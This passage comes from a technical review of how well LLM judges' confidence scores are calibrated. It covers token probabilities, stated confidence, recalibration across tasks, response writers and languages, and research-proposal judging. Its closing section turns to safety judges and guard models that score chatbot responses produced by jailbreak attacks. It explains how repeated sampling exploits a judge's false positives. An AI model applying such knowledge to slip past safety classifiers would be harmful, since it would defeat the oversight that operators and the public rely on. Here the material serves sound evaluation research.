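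On 57 of these claims, the dataset's label was "conflicting" but the judge chose a side. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens for any of them. In a separate run, the same model had to list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. It chose a side on 58 of the conflicting claims, and on 27 of those it had listed evidence against its verdict, which was a reason for doubt that the token probability could not show.

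Qi and colleagues found similar saturation in their experiments on VERDI, a method they developed for estimating a judge's confidence from its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini checked 1,681 news summaries from SummEval against the original articles, 500 general claims from FEVER against Wikipedia passages, and 500 scientific claims from SciFact against biomedical abstracts. Between 99.4% and 100% of its verdict-token probabilities were above 0.999. The table gives the AUROC of each confidence measure.

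| Judge and measure | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | | | |
| Token probability | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Length of the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.574 | – |
| Agreement of five runs (500 items) | 0.652 | 0.582 | – |
| VERDI | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | | | |
| VERDI | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | | | |
| Token probability | 0.373 | 0.494 | – |
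| VERDI | 0.681 | 0.699 | – |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | | | |
| Token probability | 0.417 | 0.421 | – |
| VERDI | 0.654 | 0.648 | – |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | | | |
| Token probability | 0.325 | 0.479 | – |
| VERDI | 0.637 | 0.560 | – |

The order of GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities was close to random on FEVER and SciFact. Saturation alone would not cause this, since 0.9999 still ranks above 0.9995. The three open-weight Qwen judges tended to give *higher* token probabilities to their errors than to their correct verdicts. This was clear on SummEval, but on FEVER the rankings from two of the three judges were close to chance.

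Running the judge five times worked much better than using one token probability on SummEval, as the decomposition predicts. It helped less on FEVER, which suggests that the judge repeats many of its mistakes there across runs.

The same model's token probabilities were much more useful on another dataset. Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, also tested GPT-4.1-mini on the company's own checks of AI-generated text about job seekers. Each check had about 476 human-labeled samples. The table gives AUROC for the four checks for which they report all three measures.

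| Check | Token probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text attribute any facts to the person? | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Are those facts accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Are the skills it mentions relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Does it avoid overpromising? | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

Token probabilities beat stated confidence in three of the four rows. The first row is based on very few errors because the judge was right 98.7% of the time, but the second and third don't have that problem. Developers can't assume that a judge's token probabilities are worthless just because it writes JSON, but they can check with a few hundred labelled verdicts.

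### Reading doubt from the reasoning

VERDI is based on the idea that a judge's written reasoning often conflicts with a mistaken verdict even when its token probability is near 1. It needs no extra model calls. The prompt has the judge split the text into separate claims, check each one against the source and then give a verdict. A program then computes three measures from this reasoning:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of steps that support the final verdict, among those that reach a conclusion.
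- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side.
- The evidence grounding score is the share of quoted text that appears in the source document, with longer quotations counting more.

Four simpler features are counts of words, hedges such as "however", negations such as "not", and quotations. A logistic regression fitted to labelled verdicts combines all seven features into a confidence score.

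In one of the paper's examples, a judge checks three claims about a job candidate. The résumé supports five years of Python experience and a cloud certification, but doesn't mention leading a team of 12. The judge answers "No" because one claim is fabricated. Two of the three claims are on the majority side, so the margin is 0.67. Only one of the three steps supports "No", so by the definition the alignment should be 0.33. The paper gives 0.67.

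The example also shows a weakness in the measure. Under the prompt, the judge must answer "No" if *any* claim is fabricated, so the two supported claims don't contradict the verdict. Low alignment can mean either that a judge's verdict doesn't follow from its findings or that the judge has correctly found one false claim among several true ones.

The evidence that contradictions drive VERDI's results is weak. On FEVER, the number of negations alone had an AUROC of 0.718, nearly as high as the full method's 0.737, while alignment alone scored 0.529 in the paper's comparison of feature sets. On Indeed's data, the four simple features alone scored slightly higher (0.843) than all seven (0.832). Counting negations may work partly because it indicates which verdict the judge gave, and one verdict may be wrong more often than the other. The simple features also transferred poorly between datasets,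 so a developer would need labelled verdicts for each new task.

The comparison with token probabilities also gives VERDI an advantage, because only VERDI was fitted to labels. Fitting the token probabilities to labels could have reversed their ranking where they tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones. For Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval, this reversal would raise their score from 0.325 to 0.675, above VERDI's 0.637.

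No method of this kind can detect an error when the judge reasons consistently to the wrong answer. On FEVER, 59% of the wrong verdicts fit this pattern, with an alignment of 0.8 or more. VERDI also works only for checking claims against evidence, not for comparing two responses.

### Answering without reasoning first

Another way to avoid saturation is to have the judge give its verdict without reasoning first. The token probabilities then reflect the judge's whole distribution, because they aren't conditioned on earlier reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) makes the main case for using this distribution.

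One study tested GPT-4o and three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models on RewardBench and MT-Bench. In one format, the judge rated each response from 1 to 9. The study compared the rating the judge wrote, which was its most probable one, with the average of all nine ratings weighted by their token probabilities.

Suppose the judge gives a rating of 7 a probability of 0.6 for both responses, and puts the remaining 0.4 on 8 for response A and on 6 for response B. The written ratings tie at 7, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6, which favors A. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's written ratings tied on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35%. The averages were right on about 70% of those tied pairs.

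Across all formats, the average was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. It also lowered the mean squared error, a generalization of the Brier score. When the judges gave ratings without reasoning on RewardBench, the error fell from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Reasoning before giving a verdict narrowed the distribution of verdicts for both models with a reported spread. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its verdict on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. When judges gave scores, the averages were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

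However, skipping the reasoning can make a weak judge much less accurate. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained to evaluate text, chose the better of two MT-Bench responses 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it. The distribution a judge produces without reasoning is complete, but it applies to the verdicts the judge reaches without reasoning, which are sometimes much worse than those it reaches with reasoning.

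Wang and colleagues used one short explanation per verdict, so their results with reasoning come from a single term of the sum. They tested neither stated confidence nor averaging over many runs. Their work shows only that token probabilities contain more information than the bare verdict, though people often cite it as a reason to prefer token probabilities to stated confidence.

### Warning the judge that it is overconfident

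There is also a theoretical argument for asking the judge to state a number. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) point out that predicting an outcome and estimating its probability are different tasks. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model trained to predict correctly should always answer "heads", with a token probability near 1. The 0.7 appears only if the model reports it. Similarly, a judge trained to maximize accuracy should always answer "No" when a solution is 70% likely to be wrong.

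The argument doesn't apply to models trained specifically to estimate probabilities, which could include verifiers trained on labelled solutions, such as Zhang and colleagues' generative verifiers. It also doesn't show that the numbers models state are accurate.

Hsiao tested how far the prompt can improve those numbers, using up to 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and developers of open-weight models. The basic prompt asks for a verdict and a confidence, and explains what each range of confidence means. Hsiao added two components:

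- The warning tells the judge that it has been overconfident in the past and should look for reasons why it might be wrong. It adds that the judge is especially overconfident when it answers "False".
- The debate has the judge argue for "True", argue for "False" and then decide, all within one response.

The calibration test used 2,700 items from nine AggreFact tasks, which ask whether a source document supports a statement. The table gives the equal-mass calibration error for each prompt. The last column gives the change in balanced accuracy from the basic prompt to the full one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false statements.

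| Judge | Basic prompt | With warning | With warning and debate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| o1 | 11.0% | 7.4% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 12.9% | 13.5% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
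| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

The full prompt reduced the calibration error of all ten judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest error, which fell from 8.9% to 3.8% in the paper's calibration plot and from 9.1% to 3.3% in its table. The Brier score improved in 67 of the 90 combinations of judge and task, and none of the other 23 got worse by more than chance could explain.

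Nearly all of this came from the warning. The debate alone changed the average error by at most 0.2 points. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the debate to the warning made calibration worse, so developers using similar models may do better with the warning alone.

The debate made judges use more of the confidence scale, whereas ordinary reasoning after the warning made them use less of it. Hsiao suggests that ordinary reasoning builds a case for one side, while the debate presents both cases before the judge picks a number. But wider use of the scale isn't valuable in itself, because an excellent judge should often give confidences near 100.

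With the full prompt, the five older judges lost 1.8 points of accuracy on average, and the five newer ones gained 0.7. Hsiao concludes that newer models can follow the longer instructions without losing accuracy.

The warning lowers the confidence of overconfident judges, much as a recalibration map would, so it could harm a judge that is already calibrated or underconfident. The sentence about "False" describes a specific bias, and it would push a judge in the wrong direction on a task where the judge says "True" too readily. Hsiao compares the full prompt with the basic one and with a token-based method, but not with temperature scaling of the basic prompt's confidences, which is also worth trying for a developer with labelled data.

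### Stated confidence against token probabilities on newer GPT models

In a comparison with G-Eval, Hsiao found that stated confidence has overtaken token probabilities on newer GPT models. G-Eval has the judge rate a summary and uses a weighted average rating as the score, much as in Wang and colleagues' study.

The comparison used SummEval, in which experts rated 1,700 summaries for coherence, relevance and consistency with the article. The experts agreed most about consistency and least about relevance. For each method, Hsiao measured how closely the judge's ranking of each article's summaries matched the experts' ranking. Hsiao then fitted a line across the three qualities to measure how much this correlation dropped as the experts disagreed more. It dropped less for G-Eval with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but less for stated confidence with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

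A smaller drop is not always an improvement, because scores that were equally useless on all three qualities would show no drop. The average correlation between stated confidence and expert ratings helps rule out this possibility, since it rose steadily across the four models, while G-Eval's went up and down.

Neither result measures calibration. G-Eval's score is an average rating, not the probability that a verdict is right, so it can't have a calibration error in the usual sense. There may also have been no reversal in calibration, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 already had a lower expected calibration error with stated confidence than with token probabilities in Tian and colleagues' JudgeBench test.

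The comparison also covers only those four OpenAI models, and the company has since released several newer ones. The whole study is limited to judging single responses for quality or faithfulness to a source, and leaves out pairwise judging, mathematics and code.

### Confidence in an answer from elsewhere

A judge normally rates text that another model wrote. Kim and Kang measured stated confidence under similar conditions by writing an answer into the model's reply and letting the model add only the probability that the answer was correct. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short factual questions.

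On average, the models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong answers, which were other models' mistakes on the same questions. Across 12,540 pairs of a correct and a plausible wrong answer, the correct one got more confidence in 32%, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting each tie as half correct, the models ranked the two answers correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They gave low confidence, 0.18 on average, to absurd answers, such as the answer to a different question.

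The wording of an answer affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on the list. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the correct answer, the models gave it slightly less confidence than the plausible wrong answer. On questions they had got wrong, the models also gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer.

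These results don't contradict Hsiao's. Kim and Kang's models were small, couldn't reason before stating a number and had to rely on memory, while Hsiao's judges were mostly large and had a source document to check. Together, the studies suggest that stated confidence is more trustworthy when the judge has something to check the answer against, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most.

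Judges can be poorly calibrated even when they have evidence to check against. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a panel of two Claude models and GPT-4o-mini was well calibrated on claims whose evidence pointed one way, with an expected calibration error of 0.07. But it wrongly chose a side on 28 claims with conflicting evidence. Its confidence averaged 0.90 on those claims and 0.93 when it correctly chose a side, so no confidence threshold could usefully separate the errors from the correct verdicts.

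A judge's stated uncertainty can be poorly calibrated and still carry some information. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored four responses to each of 500 prompts and gave a 95% interval around each score. The intervals had only 74% coverage, but their width correlated at 0.26 with how much a better judge would have improved the choice of response. The spread of five repeated scores had the same correlation. The gap between the top two scores correlated at 0.01, largely because they tied on 99% of prompts.

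Scores based on token probabilities depend partly on the prompt under which an answer was written. Kim and Kang compared two answers by the same model, and the one written under the prompt used for scoring got a token score 0.187 higher on average than the one written under a different prompt. When they fitted a recalibration map under one prompt and applied it to the same answers scored under another, the Brier score got worse for every model and dataset. A developer who rewrites a judge's prompt should therefore fit its recalibration map again.

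### Which vendors still return token probabilities

Among the leading closed vendors, only OpenAI still returns token probabilities, and only for some models. Hsiao lists them as missing from o1 and GPT-5, but OpenAI offered them for GPT-4.1, which came out between the two, and for some configurations of later models.

The number of tokens that a vendor lists also matters. A judge can write its verdict as "Yes", "yes" or "YES", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities q of all the forms of each verdict:

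$$p(\text{Yes})=\frac{\sum_{t\in V_{\text{Yes}}}q(t)}{\sum_{t\in V_{\text{Yes}}}q(t)+\sum_{t\in V_{\text{No}}}q(t)}$$

Here $V_{\text{Yes}}$ and $V_{\text{No}}$ are the sets of tokens that count as each verdict. If no form of "No" appears on the vendor's list, the sum over $V_{\text{No}}$ is zero and p(Yes) is exactly 1, however likely "No" was. The risk grew when OpenAI cut its list from 20 tokens to five.

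Developers who rent an open-weight model from a host may not get token probabilities either. The host that *Cherry-pick Override* used for gpt-oss-120b in its main experiment didn't return them, so the measurements described above came from a second host. With the same prompt, the model chose a side on 72 of the conflicting claims on the original host but only 57 on the second. The second host returned a few responses that couldn't be parsed, but not enough to explain the difference. Token probabilities from one host may therefore be a poor guide to verdicts from another, even when both list the same model.

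## Whether calibration carries over to new tasks and new response writers

Labelled verdicts are easy to collect for grade-school mathematics but hard to collect for much of the work that developers want judges to check. A developer may therefore fit a recalibration map on one task and use it on another, or fit it on one model's responses and keep using it for a newer model's. Both are cases of distribution shift, meaning that the responses the judge now evaluates differ from those used to measure its calibration. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested 1,176 transfers of a map from one task to another.

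Each of their judges receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and outputs one number S from 0 to 1, its estimated probability that the candidate is correct. It gives no separate verdict. "Accuracy" in their paper means the share of candidate answers that are correct, not how often the judge is right.

### What a change in accuracy can reveal

Let π be the share of correct answers in a domain, g the recalibration map, and μ the mean of g(S). Afrin and Shihab define calibration error without bins:

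$$\text{CE}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|P(\text{correct}\mid g(S))-g(S)\big|$$

Like ECE, it is always at least the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel in that gap:

$$\text{CE}\ge|\pi-\mu|$$

Developers often treat a large change in accuracy between the old domain (the source, s) and the new one (the target, t) as a sign that a map will fail. The bound shows when that is justified:

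$$\text{CE}_t\ge|\pi_t-\pi_s|-|\mu_t-\mu_s|-|\pi_s-\mu_s|$$

Suppose a developer fits a calibration map on mathematics, where 80% of answers are correct and the mean score is 0.80. On coding, 50% of answers are correct and the mean score is 0.70. The calibration error on coding is therefore at least 0.20, the difference between the mean score and the accuracy. If the mean score had also fallen to 0.50, this lower bound would be zero.

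A bound of zero doesn't mean that the map works. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a judge that gives only two scores, each to half of the answers:

| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among answers scored 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Correct among answers scored 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Correct overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The accuracy gap is zero for both targets and the scores have the same distribution everywhere, but in target B each score is wrong by 0.5. Few real judges would rank answers backwards to this extent, though smaller errors can cancel in the same way.

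Without labels from the new domain, no procedure can guarantee a small error. Suppose the judge gives every answer in the new domain the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so any procedure must return the same number q. Its error is |q − 1/4| in one case and |q − 3/4| in the other. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. If the shares are 0 and 1 instead, the same argument gives a worst-case error of at least 1/2, so no procedure can guarantee a smaller error than always answering 0.5. A calibration map may still carry over well in practice, but to know that it has, a developer needs either labels or an assumption about how the domains are related.

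### Moving a map between eight tasks

Afrin and Shihab used eight English domains: grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two sets of yes-or-no questions, summarization, coding, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, answered 40 items in each. Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters then scored all 320 answers. There are 56 possible transfers from one domain to another for each judge, or 448 for all eight. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224 transfers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56.

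The remaining 448 come from repeating the main experiment on answers by another small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Because this repeat changes the writer in both the source and the target, it tests whether the findings hold for another writer, but not whether a map fitted on one writer's answers works on another's.

The 40 items in each domain are split once, into 24 and 16. When a domain is the source, the 24 items are used to fit the map and the 16 to estimate accuracy. When it is the target, the 16 serve as a labelled probe and the 24 as the test, so no label is used both to predict and to measure the same failure.

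The table covers the 448 main transfers. A transfer counts as "made worse" if the map gave a higher Brier score on the 24 test items than the raw scores did.

| Map | Labels for fitting | Average Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the source | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from the source | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source | 0.267 | 13% |
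| Temperature scaling | 168 from the seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | 0.243 | 9% |

(Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.)

Afrin and Shihab emphasize that Platt scaling fitted on the source made 34% of transfers worse, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 target labels made 9% worse. The two differ in both method and labels, and changing either one alone achieves most of the improvement. Temperature scaling fitted on the source made 13% of transfers worse, and Platt scaling fitted on the target made 12% worse.

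The 448 transfers behind the 9% also contain only 64 distinct results, one for each judge and domain, because a map fitted only on target labels is the same whatever the source. The map did worse than the raw scores in six of the 64. The 95% interval for the 9% runs from 0% to 24%.

Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its offset depends on the source's accuracy. In about a fifth of the fits to source data, the slope fell almost to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same score. If 2 of the 24 source answers are correct, such a map gives every answer a score of about 0.08. In a target domain where 80% of answers are correct, its Brier score would be 0.67. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it has no offset.

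That makes temperature scaling safe here, but not very informative. A judge that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and the best average in the table is 0.243. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing extreme scores that were often wrong. The judges' original scores contained little information, with an average AUROC of 0.61, even though the judges could see the reference answer.

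The results for stronger judges are more relevant to current practice, but they cover only one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Afrin and Shihab treat them as descriptive. Claude's raw Brier score was 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised it to 0.284, while fitting on the target domain lowered it to 0.180 and made no transfer worse. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a worse raw score, 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised it to 0.317 and made 55% of transfers worse, while fitting on 16 labels from the target domain lowered it to 0.181. The larger increase for Claude fits the expectation that scaling fitted on another domain does more harm when the raw scores are better.

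Better Brier scores don't always lead to better decisions. In another test, a user accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, for a loss of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven domains raised the average loss from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the threshold and cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. The exact losses are hard to interpret, because if accepting a wrong answer carried the usual loss of 1, the average loss at 37% acceptance could be at most 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685, which is below the reported 0.728. Temperature scaling would have changed none of these decisions, since it never moves a score across 0.5.

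The small samples make individual transfers very noisy, but when Afrin and Shihab reran the analysis with ten different splits, temperature scaling on target labels was best or tied for best every time. The labels are also weak in two domains. For 65% of the summaries, overlap with the reference was inconclusive, so a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, of the same family and size as the model that wrote them, labeled them correct or incorrect.

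### The accuracy gap as a warning

The accuracy gap was at best a weak warning sign that Platt scaling would do harm. The correlation between the size of the gap and the change in Brier score was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and with the second writer it was 0.09. Calculating the gap from labels that overlapped with the test would have given 0.44, and a study that did this could have reported a fairly strong relationship.

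The raw scores' error on the 16 probe labels was a better guide, predicting the Brier score after recalibration for both response writers. But a developer who has those 16 labels can also use them to fit a recalibration map. Estimating the accuracy gap requires labels from the new domain too.

Afrin and Shihab also turn their bound into a certificate of failure. It replaces the true values with estimates from n labelled items per domain and subtracts a margin for sampling error:

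$$L=|\hat\pi_t-\hat\pi_s|-|\hat\mu_t-\hat\mu_s|-|\hat\pi_s-\hat\mu_s|-4\epsilon_s-2\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(4(K+1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration error of each of K candidate maps is at least its lower bound L. The developer can reject any map whose L is above the tolerance, but a low L is not evidence of good calibration.

With 16 labels per domain, six maps and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.44 and the margin is about 2.7. The accuracy gap can't exceed 1, so the certificate can't reject anything. At a tolerance of 0.10, it still can't reject anything until each domain has about 140 labels. In simulations built from the real scores, the certificate never overstated the error, but with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the maps whose calibration error exceeded 0.10.

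Much of this weakness comes from comparing the target with the source. The target labels alone can estimate π − μ for the new domain, which is a lower bound on its calibration error. With 1,024 labels and six maps, the same type of inequality would give a margin of about 0.10 instead of 0.33. The low detection rate therefore understates what a developer could learn from target labels.

### New writers for the same prompts

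Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use this more direct test to check whether a map fitted to one writer's responses still holds for another's. GPT-4.1-nano judged responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and GPT-5's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, stood in for the truth. They used responses by Llama 3.3 70B to fit a map from the judge's score and the response's length to GPT-5's rating. For each new writer, they then tested whether the average difference between GPT-5's rating and the map's prediction was zero.

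| Writer of the new responses | Result |
|---|---|
| Same model, different random seed | Passes |
| Same model, different system prompt | Passes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model | Passes |
| A writer told to be unhelpful and confusing | Fails: overrated by 0.31 |

Every row used the same prompts, so the failure comes entirely from the responses. The map overrated the unhelpful writer's responses by nearly a third of the scale, although it still ranked that writer below the others.

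The three passes are encouraging, but they cover only writers from one model family, and the ratings used as truth come from another language model. If GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 both overrate the same kind of response, this test can't detect it. A pass also means only that the errors average out, so Target B in the two-score example would pass perfectly despite a calibration error of 0.5. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this limit and suggest also checking the average difference within each tenth of the score range. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per writer for the basic test.

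Judges can also overrate their own work. In a separate experiment with Python problems, where correctness was checked with unit tests, GPT-4o-mini's mapped scores for its own solutions were too high by 0.065 on average.

Even if a judge reacts to right and wrong answers exactly as before, a new writer can break the map by being right more or less often. This is called *label shift*. By Bayes' rule, the calibrated score c then changes to

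$$\operatorname{logit}(c_t)=\operatorname{logit}(c_s)+\operatorname{logit}(\pi_t)-\operatorname{logit}(\pi_s)$$

Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated for a writer that is right 80% of the time. The same evidence from the judge justifies a score of only 0.36 for a writer that is right 20% of the time.

Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. Response A won about 51% of the test pairs. The estimate of that share was 0.14 too low when A won 30% of the pairs used for fitting, and 0.14 too high when A won 70%. An older method, which corrects the overall count of verdicts using the judge's known error rates, stayed within 0.007 on average. However, when A's share of wins was the same in the fitting and test pairs, the older method's typical error was over three times as large as the first method's (0.032 against 0.009). The older method also estimates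 only an overall share, not a confidence for each verdict.

In principle, a developer can estimate the new share of correct answers from unlabelled scores and apply the formula. Afrin and Shihab's iterative procedure for this helped when they simulated pure label shift, but it made 49% of their real transfers worse and raised the average Brier score across them by 0.023. Moving from mathematics to summarization evidently changes more than the share of correct answers.

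### Why importance weighting did not help

*Importance weighting* is another way to adapt a map without new labels. It gives more weight to the source items that resemble the target. If half of the source questions are short but only 10% of the target questions are, short source questions get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and long ones get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In general, for a complete judge input x and any loss ℓ,

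$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(g(S),Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_t(x)}{P_s(x)}$$

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The identity requires *covariate shift*, which means that the inputs may change but the probability that a given input is correct may not. Every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source. If both conditions hold and the weights are exact, fitting a map on weighted source labels is equivalent to fitting it on target labels, apart from sampling noise.

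Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, because the same answer to the same question is correct in any dataset. Overlap is harder to satisfy. Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish source questions from target questions by their words. It usually separated them perfectly, because mathematics problems and summarization requests share little vocabulary. No source question was much more similar to the target than the others, so the weights were almost equal after the usual trimming and rescaling. Weighted and unweighted Platt scaling both had an average Brier score of 0.362.

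A programming error probably doesn't explain why weighting failed on real transfers. In an artificial shift designed so that weighting had to help, the estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, and the exact weights gave 0.257. The failure could still be specific to comparing questions by their words. There might be more overlap under a representation that captured a question's difficulty, but Afrin and Shihab didn't test one.

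Landesberg and Narayan found a similar failure across writers. They tried to estimate how good a new writer's responses would be by reweighting the original writer's responses. Each weight was the probability that the new writer would produce the response, divided by the probability that the original writer would. The per-token ratios multiply, so a 2% difference per token grows to a factor of about 380 over 300 tokens. With calibrated scores and smoothed weights, the method ordered pairs of writers correctly 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

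The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is a common diagnostic, but it did not flag a problem in either study. It measures how evenly the weight is spread over the n items. It was 23.9 out of 24 in the median transfer between tasks, and above 80% of the sample for every writer after smoothing. Equal weights always give the maximum, even if the source and the target have nothing in common. Landesberg and Narayan therefore also measured what share of the original writer's responses were typical of the new writer. This share was between 19% and 49% for all writers except the near-copy with a different seed.

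They advise generating new responses with the new writer and having the judge score those. This avoids the overlap problem, but the developer still needs some labels to check the calibration map.

### Other languages

A developer who calibrates a judge in English may also use it in Hindi. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the question, the answer and the judging instruction separately. Ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in six languages, then judged their own answers by the probability they assigned to "True". Each answer stayed fixed while the judging instruction's language changed, so any change in calibration had to come from the instruction.

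Changing only that language shifted the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 0.04, which is small compared with the average ECE of 0.27 to 0.37 on the three benchmarks. Asking for the answer in the language of the question or of the judging instruction improved discrimination on two benchmarks but didn't improve calibration on either. Yeom and colleagues fitted no recalibration maps, so their results show that calibration varies with language but not how much harm a map fitted on English data would do in other languages.

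They also found that automatic labels can distort such comparisons. On a sample of multiple-choice answers, an open-weight multilingual judge marked 66.0% correct, while human reviewers accepted 37.9%. The reviewers also rejected correct choices with faulty explanations, but only about 52% of the answers matched the answer key. Over the full benchmark, the judge's labels put the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions at 0.038 instead of 0.198. Such lenient labels would also make an overconfident model look better calibrated, because they count some of its confident errors as correct.

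Studies of multilingual judges don't always record confidence. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures only whether judges give the same verdict on parallel items in different languages.

### Judging research proposals

Labels are especially scarce for tasks with no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a judge has to pick the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs.

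In the benchmark, each model writes a short justification, then gives its probability that the researcher scored the first proposal higher. Baig and colleagues average these probabilities over both orders of the proposals and two versions of the prompt, and take the proposal with the higher average probability as the verdict. They don't publish a calibration score, so it is unknown whether the models were overconfident.

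Swapping the order of the proposals changed the judges' stated probabilities by 4 percentage points on average for Fable 5 and by 25 for Qwen3.7-Max. Part of Qwen3.7-Max's change was randomness, since running it again with the same order changed its probabilities by 16 points. A single stated probability from a model this unstable is therefore a poor measure of its confidence, even if the model is well calibrated on average.

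The researchers who supplied the labels also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. After discussing a set of proposals with a partner, those who reported strong confidence agreed with researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Agreement was between 42% and 59% for the other confidence levels after discussion and for all three levels before it, so even experts' confidence was of little use before they had talked to a colleague.

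Collecting these 92 labelled pairs took about 90 hours of expert time. Four researchers rated each of 45 sets of proposals, and for every five sets, each researcher spent 90 minutes rating alone and 60 minutes in discussion. At that rate, the 16 target labels that Afrin and Shihab recommend would take about two working days of expert time, and 200 labels for Landesberg and Narayan's test would take about five weeks.

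## Audits of safety judges on responses produced by attacks

An attack on a chatbot is an attempt to make it answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers compare attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a safety judge labels the chatbot's response harmful. The judge's mistakes therefore affect published figures on how robust models are.

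Responses produced by attacks are a hard test of calibration because they often differ in style from the responses on which developers validated the judge, another case of distribution shift. Some attacks also produce many responses and keep the one that a judge scored as most harmful, so they tend to select responses whose harm the judge overestimated. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 100 and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

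### Nine guard models

A *guard model* is a language model trained to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets, using token probabilities to measure each model's confidence. Newer models have since superseded these nine.

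One dataset contains 602 attack prompts based on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the responses those prompts produced. The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) on these prompts with the ECE on plain HarmBench requests. For responses, it compares two versions of nearly the same set, one that shows the guard the plain request and another that shows it the attack prompt.

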